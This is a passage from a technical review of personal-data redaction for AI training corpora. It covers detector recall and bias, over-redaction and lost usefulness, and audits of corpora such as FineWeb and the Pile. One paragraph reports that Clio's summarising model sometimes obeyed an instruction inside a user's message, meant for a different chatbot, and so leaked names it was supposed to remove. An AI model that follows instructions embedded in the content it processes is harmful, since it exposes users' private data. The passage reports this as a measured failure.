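In another test, OpenAI separated a piece of personal data from the text that identifies it. A user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number. After a long stretch of unrelated chat, the user writes that "marigold" is 7281-0543-98217. The filter has to connect the two passages to recognise the number, and its recall falls as the distance between them grows.

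The filter's design may contribute to this. In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side of it, a window of 257 with the token itself. Each layer can carry information another 128 tokens, so a definition can influence the label of a value up to 1,024 tokens away, but beyond 128 tokens only indirectly, through the text in between. A definition more than 1,024 tokens away has no influence on the value's scores, even though the filter accepts documents of 128,000 tokens.

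OpenAI suggests instead that the training data contain too few references of this kind. Both explanations may be right. More training examples could improve recall within 1,024 tokens, but improving it over longer distances would require a different design. A long table with column headings only at the top could cause the same difficulty in ordinary documents.

### Unusual formats

OpenAI also generated examples in which the personal data appear in an awkward form or with a misleading description.

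| Change | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spacing within the item | 270 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
| Digits as words ("two six eight") | 156 | 0.674 | 0.715 |
| Misleading description | 178 | 0.687 | 0.728 |
| Phonetic alphabet ("charlie oscar") | 115 | 0.694 | 0.273 |
| Line breaks within the item | 219 | 0.812 | 0.453 |
| Look-alike symbols | 247 | 0.907 | 0.824 |
| Emoji in place of one character | 31 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
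| Very short names ("J. Lin") | 24 | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| Emoji in place of a word | 46 | 0.962 | 0.949 |
| "[dot]" in place of a full stop | 85 | 0.976 | 0.561 |

OpenAI does not give scores for the same sentences in their normal form, so the table ranks the formats by difficulty but does not show how much each one lowers recall. Some rows are also based on very few examples. A recall of 0.958 on 24 short names is consistent with a true value from about 0.80 to 0.99.

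A filter can have low precision even when it marks the text that identifies someone. In one example, line breaks split the address of a LinkedIn profile into five pieces, and the filter marked only "marissa" and "carter-1987", labeling both as names. That counts as an error because the whole string is a web address, but those two pieces identify the profile's owner. With the phonetic alphabet, precision is low because code words such as "charlie" and "oscar" are also names.

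Some of the misleading descriptions would fool a human reader too. In one example, "This is a dice-roll sequence: 298212770451", the correct answer is a gift card number. A careful reader might notice that dice have no 0, 7, 8 or 9, but would still not know what the number was.

### Other languages

In one of two tests on languages outside the six in PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI generated texts in 13 languages in roughly that benchmark's format. Recall was highest in Portuguese (0.931) and Mandarin (0.921) and lowest in Western Punjabi (0.853) and Hausa (0.801). On the benchmark's own six languages, recall ranged from 0.937 to 0.969, so the drop is moderate in most of the new languages.

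The gap is wider in the other test, which used short examples with the clue in front, in English and 11 other languages. Recall was highest for English at 0.956, followed by Korean at 0.821, and lowest for Turkish at 0.715. Scores from the two tests are not comparable because the texts differ. Portuguese, for example, scored 0.931 in the benchmark format and 0.760 in the short examples.

Uppala reports far worse results for people's names in encyclopaedic text. The filter's F1 was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian, and Uppala advises against using it on non-Latin scripts. Bengali scored 0.20, even though the filter breaks Bengali words into more tokens than Farsi or Ukrainian ones. This counts against one suspected cause of the low scores, which was that the filter breaks words in non-Latin scripts into more tokens.

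This evidence does not fully support the advice, because OpenAI did not train the filter to mark the public figures who dominate these texts. Italian and Portuguese use the Latin script but also scored only 0.05 and 0.07 on these texts, while OpenAI measured recall of 0.96 and 0.93 for them on texts closer to the filter's purpose. OpenAI also measured recall of 0.89 for Russian, which, like Ukrainian, uses the Cyrillic script. According to Uppala, there is no large set of labelled personal data in Arabic and Cyrillic scripts that could settle the question.

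Identity numbers also differ between countries. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) evaluates three detectors on a test set with identifiers from several continents, such as the US social security number and India's Aadhaar number. One detector found no personal data at all in 1.9 per cent of the texts with national identity numbers, another in 35.6 per cent and the third in 74.3 per cent. The paper links the high figures for one detector, Starpii, to its training on program code, and adds that data collection often neglects many regions.

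### Names and the people who bear them

Many names are much more common in one group than in others. *Behind the Mask* (2022) argues that if detectors miss names held mostly by one group more often than names common in another, the first group bears a higher privacy risk.

For *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao, Lim and colleagues tested how well nine detectors find names in medical records. They made 100 templates from real hospital discharge notes and filled each with names from 16 sets, producing 16,000 notes. The sets differed in gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were popular. Most detectors had statistically significant performance gaps along most of these dimensions. On average, the detectors found rare names of White Americans more often than more common names of Asian Americans, so rarity alone cannot explain the difference. They were also more likely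 to miss names that double as English words, regardless of the associated race.

Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained several detectors on 1,000 English-language hospital notes with US-style identifiers. They then replaced the names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers in the test notes with ones from other countries and left the medical text unchanged. BERT, a small language model trained to label tokens, found 99 per cent of the US identifiers and at least 97 per cent of the British, Australian and Canadian ones. It found 83 per cent of the French identifiers, 80 per cent of the Mandarin and Hindi ones, 77 per cent of the Spanish ones and 75 per cent of the Bengali ones.

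They also measured recall for names alone. Each cell below gives the figure for women's names and then for men's.

| Detector | British | French | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
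| Presidio | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.80 |

BERT found every British name but only about half of the Bengali ones. Average recall would hide this gap in a collection with few Bengali names.

Gender affects how often detectors find a name much less than origin does. Zambare and colleagues slightly overstate this when they conclude that there is no gender disparity. Eleven of their 13 detectors found French men's names more often than French women's, though by six percentage points at most. The largest gap was in the opposite direction, with pyDeid, a detector based on rules and word lists, finding 80 per cent of Mandarin women's names and 69 per cent of Mandarin men's.

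Llama 70B, a large general model that was prompted rather than trained for the task, found 99 per cent of the names in every group except Mandarin men's names, where it found 98 per cent. But it also masked a lot of harmless text, with a precision between 0.62 and 0.81 on the five sets of non-English identifiers. It is also too slow to be practical for a training corpus, processing 10 words per second on two graphics processors, compared with about 2,000 for BERT on one.

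When the researchers retrained BERT on more varied data, with identifiers from every tested origin except Bengali, its recall on the Bengali set rose from 0.75 to 0.995. Real names may be harder to detect, because the same software library generated the identifiers for both training and testing, and its lists for some languages are short. Still, the result suggests that much of the inequality comes from the choice of training data, which developers can change easily.

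### Names that resemble other words

A name can be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to ethnic origin. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* tests more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One is the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. The researchers put each name into two-sentence texts where it could refer to a person or a thing, such as one beginning "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names.

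GPT-5 found 97 per cent of the popular names but 72 per cent of the unusual ones, and only 12 per cent of those that resemble minerals. Flair, an older name recogniser, found 83 per cent of the unusual names. The newer Gemini 3.0 models found 92 to 93 per cent, so newer models have closed much of the gap. The type of mistake also matters, because a detector that mistakes a surname for a company name may still remove it, whereas the models often gave mineral-like names no label at all.

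These texts are deliberately difficult. The 204 people surveyed recognised 66 per cent of the unusual names as names of people, in a sample weighted towards names that models often miss. They also classified 40 per cent of the names of real places, companies and other things as names of people.

Usernames cause similar problems. GPT-5-mini had a recall of 0.37 on more than 4,000 real Reddit usernames that look like hyphenated phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog", compared with 0.87 on the names of 200 active accounts.

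The same researchers tested how a user's own instructions affect redaction. Anthropic's Clio system uses the company's Claude models to summarise users' conversations for analysis, with instructions to leave out names and other proper nouns. The researchers ran Clio's published instructions on simulated conversations in which a user asks a chatbot to paraphrase a text. Across the five kinds of unusual name, an average of 3.9 per cent of the summaries contained the name. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message telling the chatbot to keep the name intact even if it looked like a typo, the share rose to 18.2 per cent, because the summarising model sometimes followed an instruction meant for the chatbot. For popular names the share stayed at 7.6 per cent, and the names that appeared were mostly ones that are also places, such as Austin and Virginia.

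Clio later rates the privacy of its summaries, and this step lowered the rating for most of the leaked names, but not for about 10 per cent of them. Asking a chatbot to leave a name alone is an ordinary request, so this failure can happen without an attacker.

### How often the hard cases occur

A detector's recall on real text depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. At the rates OpenAI measured, the Privacy Filter would find 86 per cent of phone numbers if nine in ten had a clue in front of them, and 62 per cent if only half did. Synthetic tests cannot show which mix is closer to a given corpus, because their makers choose how many examples of each kind to write.

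Tests on real documents give some indication of the total effect. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, ran several detectors on 1,067 US police reports. The Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6 per cent of the narratives, Presidio in 71.3 per cent, and GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool run here with the general model GPT-5.4, in 22.8 per cent. The researchers used a language model to find the remaining names and corrected its counts with a human-labelled sample.

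These figures are shares of documents, so they do not give recall directly. If misses were independent and the filter's recall were 0.994, as it is for names with a clue in front, a narrative would need about 180 mentions of names for the chance of at least one miss to reach two in three. At 0.885, its recall for names without a clue, nine mentions would be enough. Police narratives can be long, but 0.885 looks closer to the truth for most of them. Some of the names left in may belong to police officers, whom the filter might not treat as private persons. Walia and colleagues do not break down the missed names by cause, so the share due to unusual names, missing clues or odd formatting is unknown.

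## Measurements of over-redaction and lost usefulness

The simplest way to leave fewer names in a text is to make the detector mark more of it, but each extra mark may remove something harmless. Developers redact a corpus so that they can keep using it, and removing harmless text leaves less for a model to learn from.

### Why false alarms can outnumber hits

A detector set to mark more words catches more personal data, but it also marks more harmless words with similar scores. When personal data is rare, the detector has far more chances to mark a harmless word by mistake than to find personal data.

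Suppose a corpus of a million words contains 1,000 words of personal data, and a developer tries a detector at three settings. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless words that the detector marks as personal data.

| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Right removals | Wrong removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.47 |
| Middle | 0.98 | 0.5% | 980 | 4,995 | 0.16 |
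| Loose | 0.995 | 2% | 995 | 19,980 | 0.05 |

At the middle setting, the detector removes one in 200 harmless words, but five of every six words it removes are harmless. The loose setting protects 15 more words of personal data but removes another 14,985 harmless words, about 1,000 for each additional word protected.

If p is the share of words that are personal data, then:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

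If 50,000 of the million words were personal data instead of 1,000, the middle setting would have a precision of 0.91. A detector can therefore have high precision on a benchmark packed with invented identifiers but not on web pages, even if its error rates are the same on both.

The trade-off applies to different settings of one detector. A better detector can improve recall and precision together.

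### Fractions that look like dates

In a maths lesson, 4/12 is usually a fraction, but a detector may take it for a date. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in 1,000 sessions, containing 115,620 messages, from a US tutoring platform. The platform had already redacted the messages with Presidio and its own rules, and its privacy policy prevented it from sharing the originals. The researchers therefore had a language model judge from the surrounding messages whether each redaction had hidden personal data, and write plausible text to fill the gap. They checked its output on 100 transcripts and revised their instructions until they had resolved at least 95 per cent of the faults they found. The resulting benchmark is MathEd-PII.

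Only 4 per cent of the messages contained a redaction, but 65 per cent of those messages had at least one wrong redaction. More than 99 per cent of the items labelled as driving licence numbers and 93 per cent of those labelled as phone numbers were not personal data. In a message about converting radians to degrees, the software had apparently replaced the 180 in "180/pi" with a placeholder for a course number. It had also missed personal data, mostly names, in 201 messages. Presidio can miss a name because a student types it in lower case, as in "hey olivia".

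Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the wrong redactions to mathematics. They identified mathematical passages by mathematical vocabulary and similarity of meaning. These passages make up 36.6 per cent of the corpus and contain 55.5 per cent of the wrong redactions according to the paper's summary, or 73 per cent according to the detailed counts (2,539 of 3,468). Both figures support the explanation, but the researchers chose thresholds that put as many wrong redactions as possible into the mathematical passages. The pattern still held at every threshold they tried.

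They then ran several detectors on the repaired transcripts. Presidio had a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.38. The table gives the F1 of three language models under each of three prompts. The first prompt only lists the types of personal data, the second also warns about mathematics, and the third states whether each message belongs to a mathematical passage.

| Model | Basic prompt | Warning about maths | Passage labels |
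|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.818 | 0.796 | 0.821 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.758 |

Domain-aware prompts substantially outperform Presidio, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, but so does the basic prompt, and nearly all the improvement came from switching to a language model. The passage labels helped slightly more in mathematical passages, where they raised Gemini's precision from 0.80 to 0.82 and its recall from 0.59 to 0.62. The comparison may also favour language models, because one of them produced the labels.

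When a type of information is rarely personal data, detecting it can produce mostly false positives, as happened with dates. The test data contain three dates that count as personal data. Presidio marked 3,386 others, and Gemini with passage labels marked 16 others. A developer who cannot afford a language model could turn off Presidio's date detection. On these figures, doing so would miss at most three personal dates and raise Presidio's precision from 0.25 to about 0.60.

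### Facts removed and facts kept

Wrong removals range from harmless ones to ones that make a paragraph useless, so counting them does not show how much they matter. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) instead counts the facts that survive redaction. It uses 514 texts, of which two-thirds are emails from the energy company Enron and the rest are government emails and student essays. A language model listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from these texts and drafted 187 policies on what to keep secret, such as the names of instructors. Two people then reviewed and corrected the model's work.

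A system redacts a text according to a policy, and GPT-4.1-mini judges which facts a reader could still infer. The benchmark has two scores:

- security = sensitive facts removed / all sensitive facts;
- utility = harmless facts kept / all harmless facts.

If an email contains four sensitive and six harmless facts, a system that removes three of each scores 75 per cent for security (the share of sensitive facts removed) and 50 per cent for utility (the share of harmless facts kept). In checks, the judge wrongly rejected 1.5 per cent of facts that the text supported and wrongly accepted 2.6 per cent of facts that the text no longer supported.

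Jeon and colleagues tested eleven models, which either masked words or rewrote the text once or twice. The table gives both scores, in per cent, for five of them.

| Model | Security: masking | Security: one rewrite | Security: two rewrites | Utility: masking | Utility: one rewrite | Utility: two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |
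| GPT-4.1-nano | 40.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 | 76.8 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |

Masking kept most harmless facts but left about half or more of the sensitive ones in place. Every combination of model and method that removed over 70 per cent of the sensitive facts also lost more than half of the harmless ones. A second rewrite by GPT-5-mini raised security by 17.5 points but lowered utility by 19.6 points.

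One likely reason is that sensitive and harmless facts share words. Four of the ten facts listed for one Enron email mention its sender, Phillip Allen, so removing his name affects all four, even if only one is sensitive.

Many of the policies protect business plans or diplomatic matters, so redacting only personal data might reduce usefulness less. The models are also more than a year old. Newer ones may do better, but their results would still depend on the annotators' view of what is sensitive, and people often disagree about that.

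### Image classifiers trained without faces

Removing information does not always harm a trained model, because its task may not depend on that information. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a collection of 1.4 million labelled photographs widely used to compare image classifiers. Only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people, but 17 per cent of the photographs show at least one face. Amazon's face detector located the faces, and paid workers corrected the results. In 50 photographs of gorillas, the detector made 32 false detections, seven of which remained after correction.

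The researchers trained 15 network designs on the original images, on images with blurred faces and on images with grey patches over the faces. They tested each network on images treated in the same way as its training images. Average accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the originals, 69.4 per cent with blurring and 69.1 per cent with patches.

The loss was much larger for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. For harmonicas and masks, the share of images with the right answer among a network's top five guesses fell by almost nine percentage points. Accuracy on the top guess fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most of these photographs contain no human face. The breeds look so alike that which one a network picks is close to arbitrary, so a change in a single category is weak evidence of damage.

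Yang and colleagues also adapted the trained networks to other tasks. Networks trained on images with obfuscated faces recognised objects and scenes about as well as those trained on the original images. On a test of facial features such as smiles, some network designs did worse with obfuscation and others did better. The networks could learn about faces from the unblurred photographs used for adaptation. These results cover classifiers, and obfuscation might do more harm to a model that generates pictures of people. The results also do not establish how obfuscation affects models that match images with captions, such as those trained on DataComp's blurred faces.

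### Language models and redacted text

The effect of redaction on language models also depends on the task. Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, replaced names, places, organisations, dates and other items with type labels and fine-tuned two small models on the redacted text. One model, BART, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.7 per cent accuracy, with or without redaction. But its F1 score for finding answers to questions in a passage fell from 74.9 to 57.7 per cent with redaction, probably because the model needed the missing names and dates.

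Other classification tests also found small losses. In *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), a small model estimated the sentiment of the original conversations from their redacted versions with an average error of about 0.03.

 

In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained classifiers on original court cases and had them predict human rights violations from redacted ones. F1 fell by two points at most when type labels replaced names and dates. An average like this can hide losses that matter to a reader. In one of their medical examples, redaction removed a woman's age by changing "a 54-year-old female" to "a [DATE] female".

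The types of data redacted also affect how useful the text remains. Pal and colleagues gave school maths problems to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further. It solved 96.9 per cent of the original problems, 90.1 per cent of those with only names, places and organisations hidden, and 44.6 per cent of the fully redacted ones.

Standard measures can fail to show that redaction has made a model less useful. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations with and without redaction by Presidio. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose only from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical set. But on tasks that required the user's own details, such as editing an email to a doctor, the model trained on redacted text left placeholders in 36 per cent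 of its medical answers and 15 per cent of its legal ones, while the model trained on the original text left none. Presidio had also masked some medication quantities as dates of birth and left nearly half of the mentions of places unmasked.

### Public figures and historical records

Much of the knowledge in an encyclopaedia or a history book depends on names. If a detector removes the name from "Marie Curie discovered polonium in 1898", a model can still learn from the sentence that someone discovered polonium in 1898, but not who.

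Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed names from training text to make models rely on supplied documents instead of memory. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with numbered placeholders for people, places, organisations and other named things. In their largest run, on 20 billion tokens, the ordinary model answered 33.8 per cent of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, and the placeholder model answered 3.7 per cent. When the researchers supplied a text containing the answer, the placeholder model did better, answering 45.6 per cent against the ordinary model's 38.9 per cent.

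The fall from 33.8 to 3.7 per cent overstates how much redacting personal data would reduce a model's usefulness. The researchers removed far more than people's names. They also applied the same process to the test questions, and no model can answer from memory where "PERSON1" was born, whatever it learned in training.

Developers can try to exempt public figures from redaction, as OpenAI did with its Privacy Filter. But many of the people the filter still marked in Uppala's encyclopaedic texts were probably public figures, so these seemingly correct detections may be over-redaction.

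Historical records pose a harder problem. The GDPR does not cover a mill worker named in a newspaper from 1880, because he is dead. But a sentence about him may look like one about a living private person, and no list of famous people would include him. The publication date would help if the detector could use it, but it would help less with a recent family history that names both the worker and his living descendants.

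### Placeholders and realistic substitutes

The loss also depends on what replaces the original text. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o mini on stories that require several steps of reasoning. It scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, about the same as with the original text. It scored 0.58 with type labels alone and 0.52 with one marker for everything, probably because it could no longer tell the characters apart. Numbering does not help when the question depends on what a word means. When their tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, a model that had answered the original question correctly got it wrong.

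These tests changed only the text given to models that had already been trained. Placeholders in training data have a further drawback, because the model learns to write them. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, used two million notes on intensive care patients in which placeholders had already replaced the identifiers. They trained one set of models on these notes and another on a copy with realistic substitutes. Asked for the missing word after "Dr.", a model trained on placeholders produced an asterisk, while one trained on substitutes produced "Jones".

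Landes and colleagues then trained the models to find identifiers in other medical notes. The more natural text, with substitutes, gave slightly better results for both sizes of XLM-RoBERTa but slightly worse results for the large version of RoBERTa. They did not have the original identifiers, so they could not measure how much redaction itself had reduced performance. Deußer and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which a clinical model performed almost identically after training on notes with substitutes, and another study in which losses varied across five clinical tasks.

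Substitutes can also introduce false facts into training data. Landes and colleagues' program drew ages at random between 1 and 110 and dates between 2010 and 2022, so a note about childbirth could describe an 80-year-old patient, and a discharge could come before the admission. Across many notes, the random ages would weaken the real link between age and illness. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) warns that a substitute may not fit its context. If "Paris" is replaced with "Leeds", for example, the text might still mention the Eiffel Tower. Synthetic details in scanned documents, such as those in the RVL-CDIP collection, carry the same risk.

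When software replaces a public figure's name with another name, it can create a specific false claim that reads naturally, such as "Susan Cooper discovered polonium." If the software uses the same substitute throughout a corpus, repetition makes the model more likely to learn the false claim. Using a new substitute in each document avoids repeating the same error, but the model still cannot learn the truth. A substitute may also be a real person's name, and the model could then connect that person with someone else's illness.

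Cohen and colleagues also trained models on text with shuffled names. These models were slightly better than ordinary ones at answering questions from a supplied text, so training on false names does not necessarily harm reading comprehension. The test does not measure which false claims a model would repeat from memory.

Developers can avoid some of these errors by choosing a replacement that suits each type of data. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them, and replacing an age with an age range loses precision but is still accurate. Replacing a phone number with a random one does little harm as long as the new number belongs to nobody.

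## Audits of text corpora after filtering

The makers of large open text corpora avoid most of this damage by redacting very little. They usually remove email addresses and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), and sometimes phone numbers, but leave names in place.

### What the pipelines remove

Many of these corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that its makers anonymised two types of personal data before release, email addresses and public IP addresses. Its multilingual successor covers 1,868 language-script pairs, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). *EngGPT2* (2026), which presents a language model, describes the same two removals for all FineWeb data and warns that names and phone numbers may remain. People who find their own details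 in the data can request removal through a form.

Other corpora have slightly longer lists of the personal data types they redact. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens. *The Common Pile v0.1*, by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), presents a corpus of openly licensed text, and *The German Commons* (2025) presents one in German. *Apertus* (2025) documents the training data of an open multilingual model and describes its redaction as "best-effort". The exception is *StarCoder* (2023), whose makers trained a personal-data detector for program code that also looks for names.

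| Corpus | Emails | Phones | IP addresses | Other types | Names | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | yes | no | public ones | – | no | patterns |
| Dolma (2024 version) | yes | yes | yes | – | no | patterns |
| Common Pile, training version | yes | yes | yes | – | no | patterns |
| German Commons | yes | yes | yes | card and bank account numbers, web addresses | no | patterns and Presidio |
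| Apertus training data | yes | no | yes | bank account numbers | no | patterns |
| StarCoder training data | yes | no | yes | keys, passwords | full names | trained detector |

The Common Pile's makers redacted personal data only in the version they used to train their own models. They distribute the corpus itself in a fairly raw state, so anyone who trains on it has to redact it themselves.

StarCoder's detector had an F1 score above 90 per cent for names, emails and IP addresses, and 73 per cent for passwords. A later rule discards detections of names that contain no space, so a surname on its own stays in the code.

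Speed is one reason the lists are short. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, call tools such as Presidio "infeasibly slow" for training corpora. Whether Presidio is too slow depends on the size of the corpus. The German Commons team ran it on 154 billion tokens, about a hundredth of FineWeb, but used it only for types of personal data with a fixed format, not for names.

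If its patterns find five or fewer matches for personal data on a page, Dolma replaces each one with a placeholder. If they find six or more, it deletes the page, on the grounds that a page full of phone numbers and email addresses probably exposes other personal data too. Dolma reports that 0.02 per cent of documents fell into the first group and 0.001 per cent into the second.

Dolma's figures imply that only about one document in 5,000 matched any personal-data pattern, which looks too low. In C4, another web corpus, similar patterns produced 7.7 million email detections across 365 million documents, or about one for every 47 documents. Earlier filters may have removed many pages with contact details from Dolma, but they would have had to remove nearly all of them to explain the gap.

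The types of personal data that the pipelines leave in are much more common than the types they remove. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 93,695 records from a web-scraping tool, most of which contain the text of a web page. The filter marked a person's name in 43.3 per cent of the records, a phone number in 5.6 per cent and an email address in 5.5 per cent. Nobody checked these detections by hand. Many of the pages come from book retailers and academic publishers, so many of the names probably belong to authors. The proportions will differ in other corpora. Still, a pipeline that removed every email and IP address from these records would leave nearly all the names.

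### Dropping the whole conversation

Users of the French government's compar:IA service put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The service publishes the conversations as training and research data. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, explain that a language model first flags conversations likely to contain personal or sensitive information, and the service leaves out each flagged conversation entirely, along with its votes. This removes about 5 per cent of conversations. The team rejected masking because it can miss items, distort the meaning or leave enough detail to identify someone.

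Dropping a whole conversation protects every item of personal data in it, even if the detector finds only one. Suppose a conversation contains three items and the detector finds each with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. Masking leaves at least one item exposed with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Dropping fails only if the detector misses all three, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. Dropping also removes indirect identifiers, such as a job or a town, if the detector finds something else in the conversation. For a conversation with one item, the two methods fail equally often.

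The 5 per cent figure covers only removals and does not measure how much personal data the detector missed. Termignon and colleagues do not report the detector's recall. They offer a public form for reporting conversations that should have been removed, but this helps only if someone reads the published data and recognises a problem. They also keep the raw data, including the excluded conversations, and make it available to researchers on request.

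A web corpus could not easily copy this policy, because dropping every page with a person's name would remove more than two-fifths of a collection like the scraping records. It would also remove a larger share of news, biography and history than of product listings. compar:IA may have a similar imbalance on a smaller scale, since people asking about their own illness or job are more likely to trigger the detector than people asking about chemistry.

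### Email addresses in Slovak FineWeb2

*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, October 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a pipeline removes what it targets. The audit used an AI agent to search the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 for defects such as spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak, and its figures on personal data are a by-product. In a sample of about two million documents, 3.74 per cent contained one of FineWeb2's anonymisation placeholders and 0.009 per cent contained an email address that the pipeline had missed.

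About 76,000 of the audited documents contain a placeholder and 180 still contain an address, a ratio of roughly 400 to one. If the same shares hold for the whole Slovak part, about 990,000 documents contain placeholders and 2,400 still contain an address. This is strong evidence that the email scrubbing works. It probably works in other languages too, because email addresses look much the same in all of them, but the audit did not test that.

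The ratio may still make the pipeline look slightly better than it is. An automatic search finds only addresses in a form it recognises, so both the pipeline and the audit could miss one written as "jana (at) firma.sk". The figures also count documents rather than addresses, so a document with ten addresses counts once.

Šuppa and colleagues' conclusion that FineWeb2's anonymisation is "close to complete" holds for email addresses but not for personal data in general. If a club's web page gave its treasurer's name, mobile number and email address, the FineWeb2 version would have a placeholder for the email address but still include the name and number. The audit would count this page among its 3.74 per cent of successes. FineWeb2 has no placeholder for names, so counting placeholders cannot show how many names remain.

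Personal data that remains after filtering can be repeated during training. FineWeb2 removes duplicate pages but records the number of copies of each, and it proposes using these counts to repeat some documents up to ten times. Any name or number left in those documents would be repeated with them.

### Two counts of the Pile

Subramani and colleagues counted personal data directly in the Pile, a widely used collection of web pages, papers, books, code and other text. They wrote R&R, a set of patterns and extra rules for finding email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers. One rule discards placeholders such as 123-456-7890, and another checks that the area code is valid. They ran R&R on the whole corpus, checked 250 matches of each type by hand and used the share that were real to estimate the true number.

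In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already done much the same for ten corpora, including the Pile. They used simpler patterns and checked 100 matches of each type where there were that many. The table compares the two sets of results for the Pile, in millions.

| Type | 2026: detections | 2026: precision | 2026: expected real | 2023: detections | 2023: precision | 2023: expected real |
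|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 | 77% | 12.6 | 46.2 | 43% | 19.9 |
| IP addresses | 7.8 | 57% | 4.4 | 8.5 | 48% | 4.1 |
| Phone numbers | 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 | 58.5 | 65% | 38.0 |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 0.17 | 17% | 0.03 | – | – | – |

More than three-quarters of R&R's phone detections were false, even with its extra rules. Subramani and colleagues give the example of 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which has ten digits and begins with the area code for Dallas. Redacting the Pile with R&R would remove about a million harmless numbers along with 280,000 phone numbers.

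The two audits roughly agree on IP addresses, but they differ by a factor of 1.6 on emails and more than 130 on phone numbers. Chance cannot explain the gap on phone numbers. With 65 real numbers among 100 checked hits, the precision of the older patterns should lie between about 55 and 74 per cent, but Subramani and colleagues measured nearly zero when they tested the same tool on the Pile.

The newer figure seems more plausible. The older pattern counts the first ten digits of a longer number, such as a twelve-digit property reference, as a phone number, and R&R excludes these. If the older estimate were right, R&R would be discarding over 99 per cent of real phone numbers, and its rules give no reason to expect that. But nobody has reconciled the two hand checks, so the number of phone numbers in the Pile remains very uncertain. The largest figure in Elazar and colleagues, an estimated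 four billion phone numbers in the English part of the web corpus mC4, is also in doubt because it relies on the older pattern.

Precision also depends heavily on the kind of text. Elazar and colleagues found that their phone pattern was right 94 per cent of the time on RedPajama, a mixed corpus with many web pages, but only 9 per cent of the time on The Stack, a collection of program code. Using it to redact The Stack would remove about ten harmless numbers for every phone number. Some of their estimates rest on very little evidence. For S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers, they report a phone precision of 100 per cent and 1.5 million phone numbers, but they had found only one hit to check.

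Neither audit measures how many people are affected. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a real email address may belong to a shop or a ministry, and then it usually isn't personal data. They also found that two-thirds of the Pile's documents are exact copies of others, so many of the 12.6 million email addresses must be repeats. The copies still matter for privacy, and models trained on the Pile can reproduce some of these addresses exactly.

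### Estimating what a detector missed

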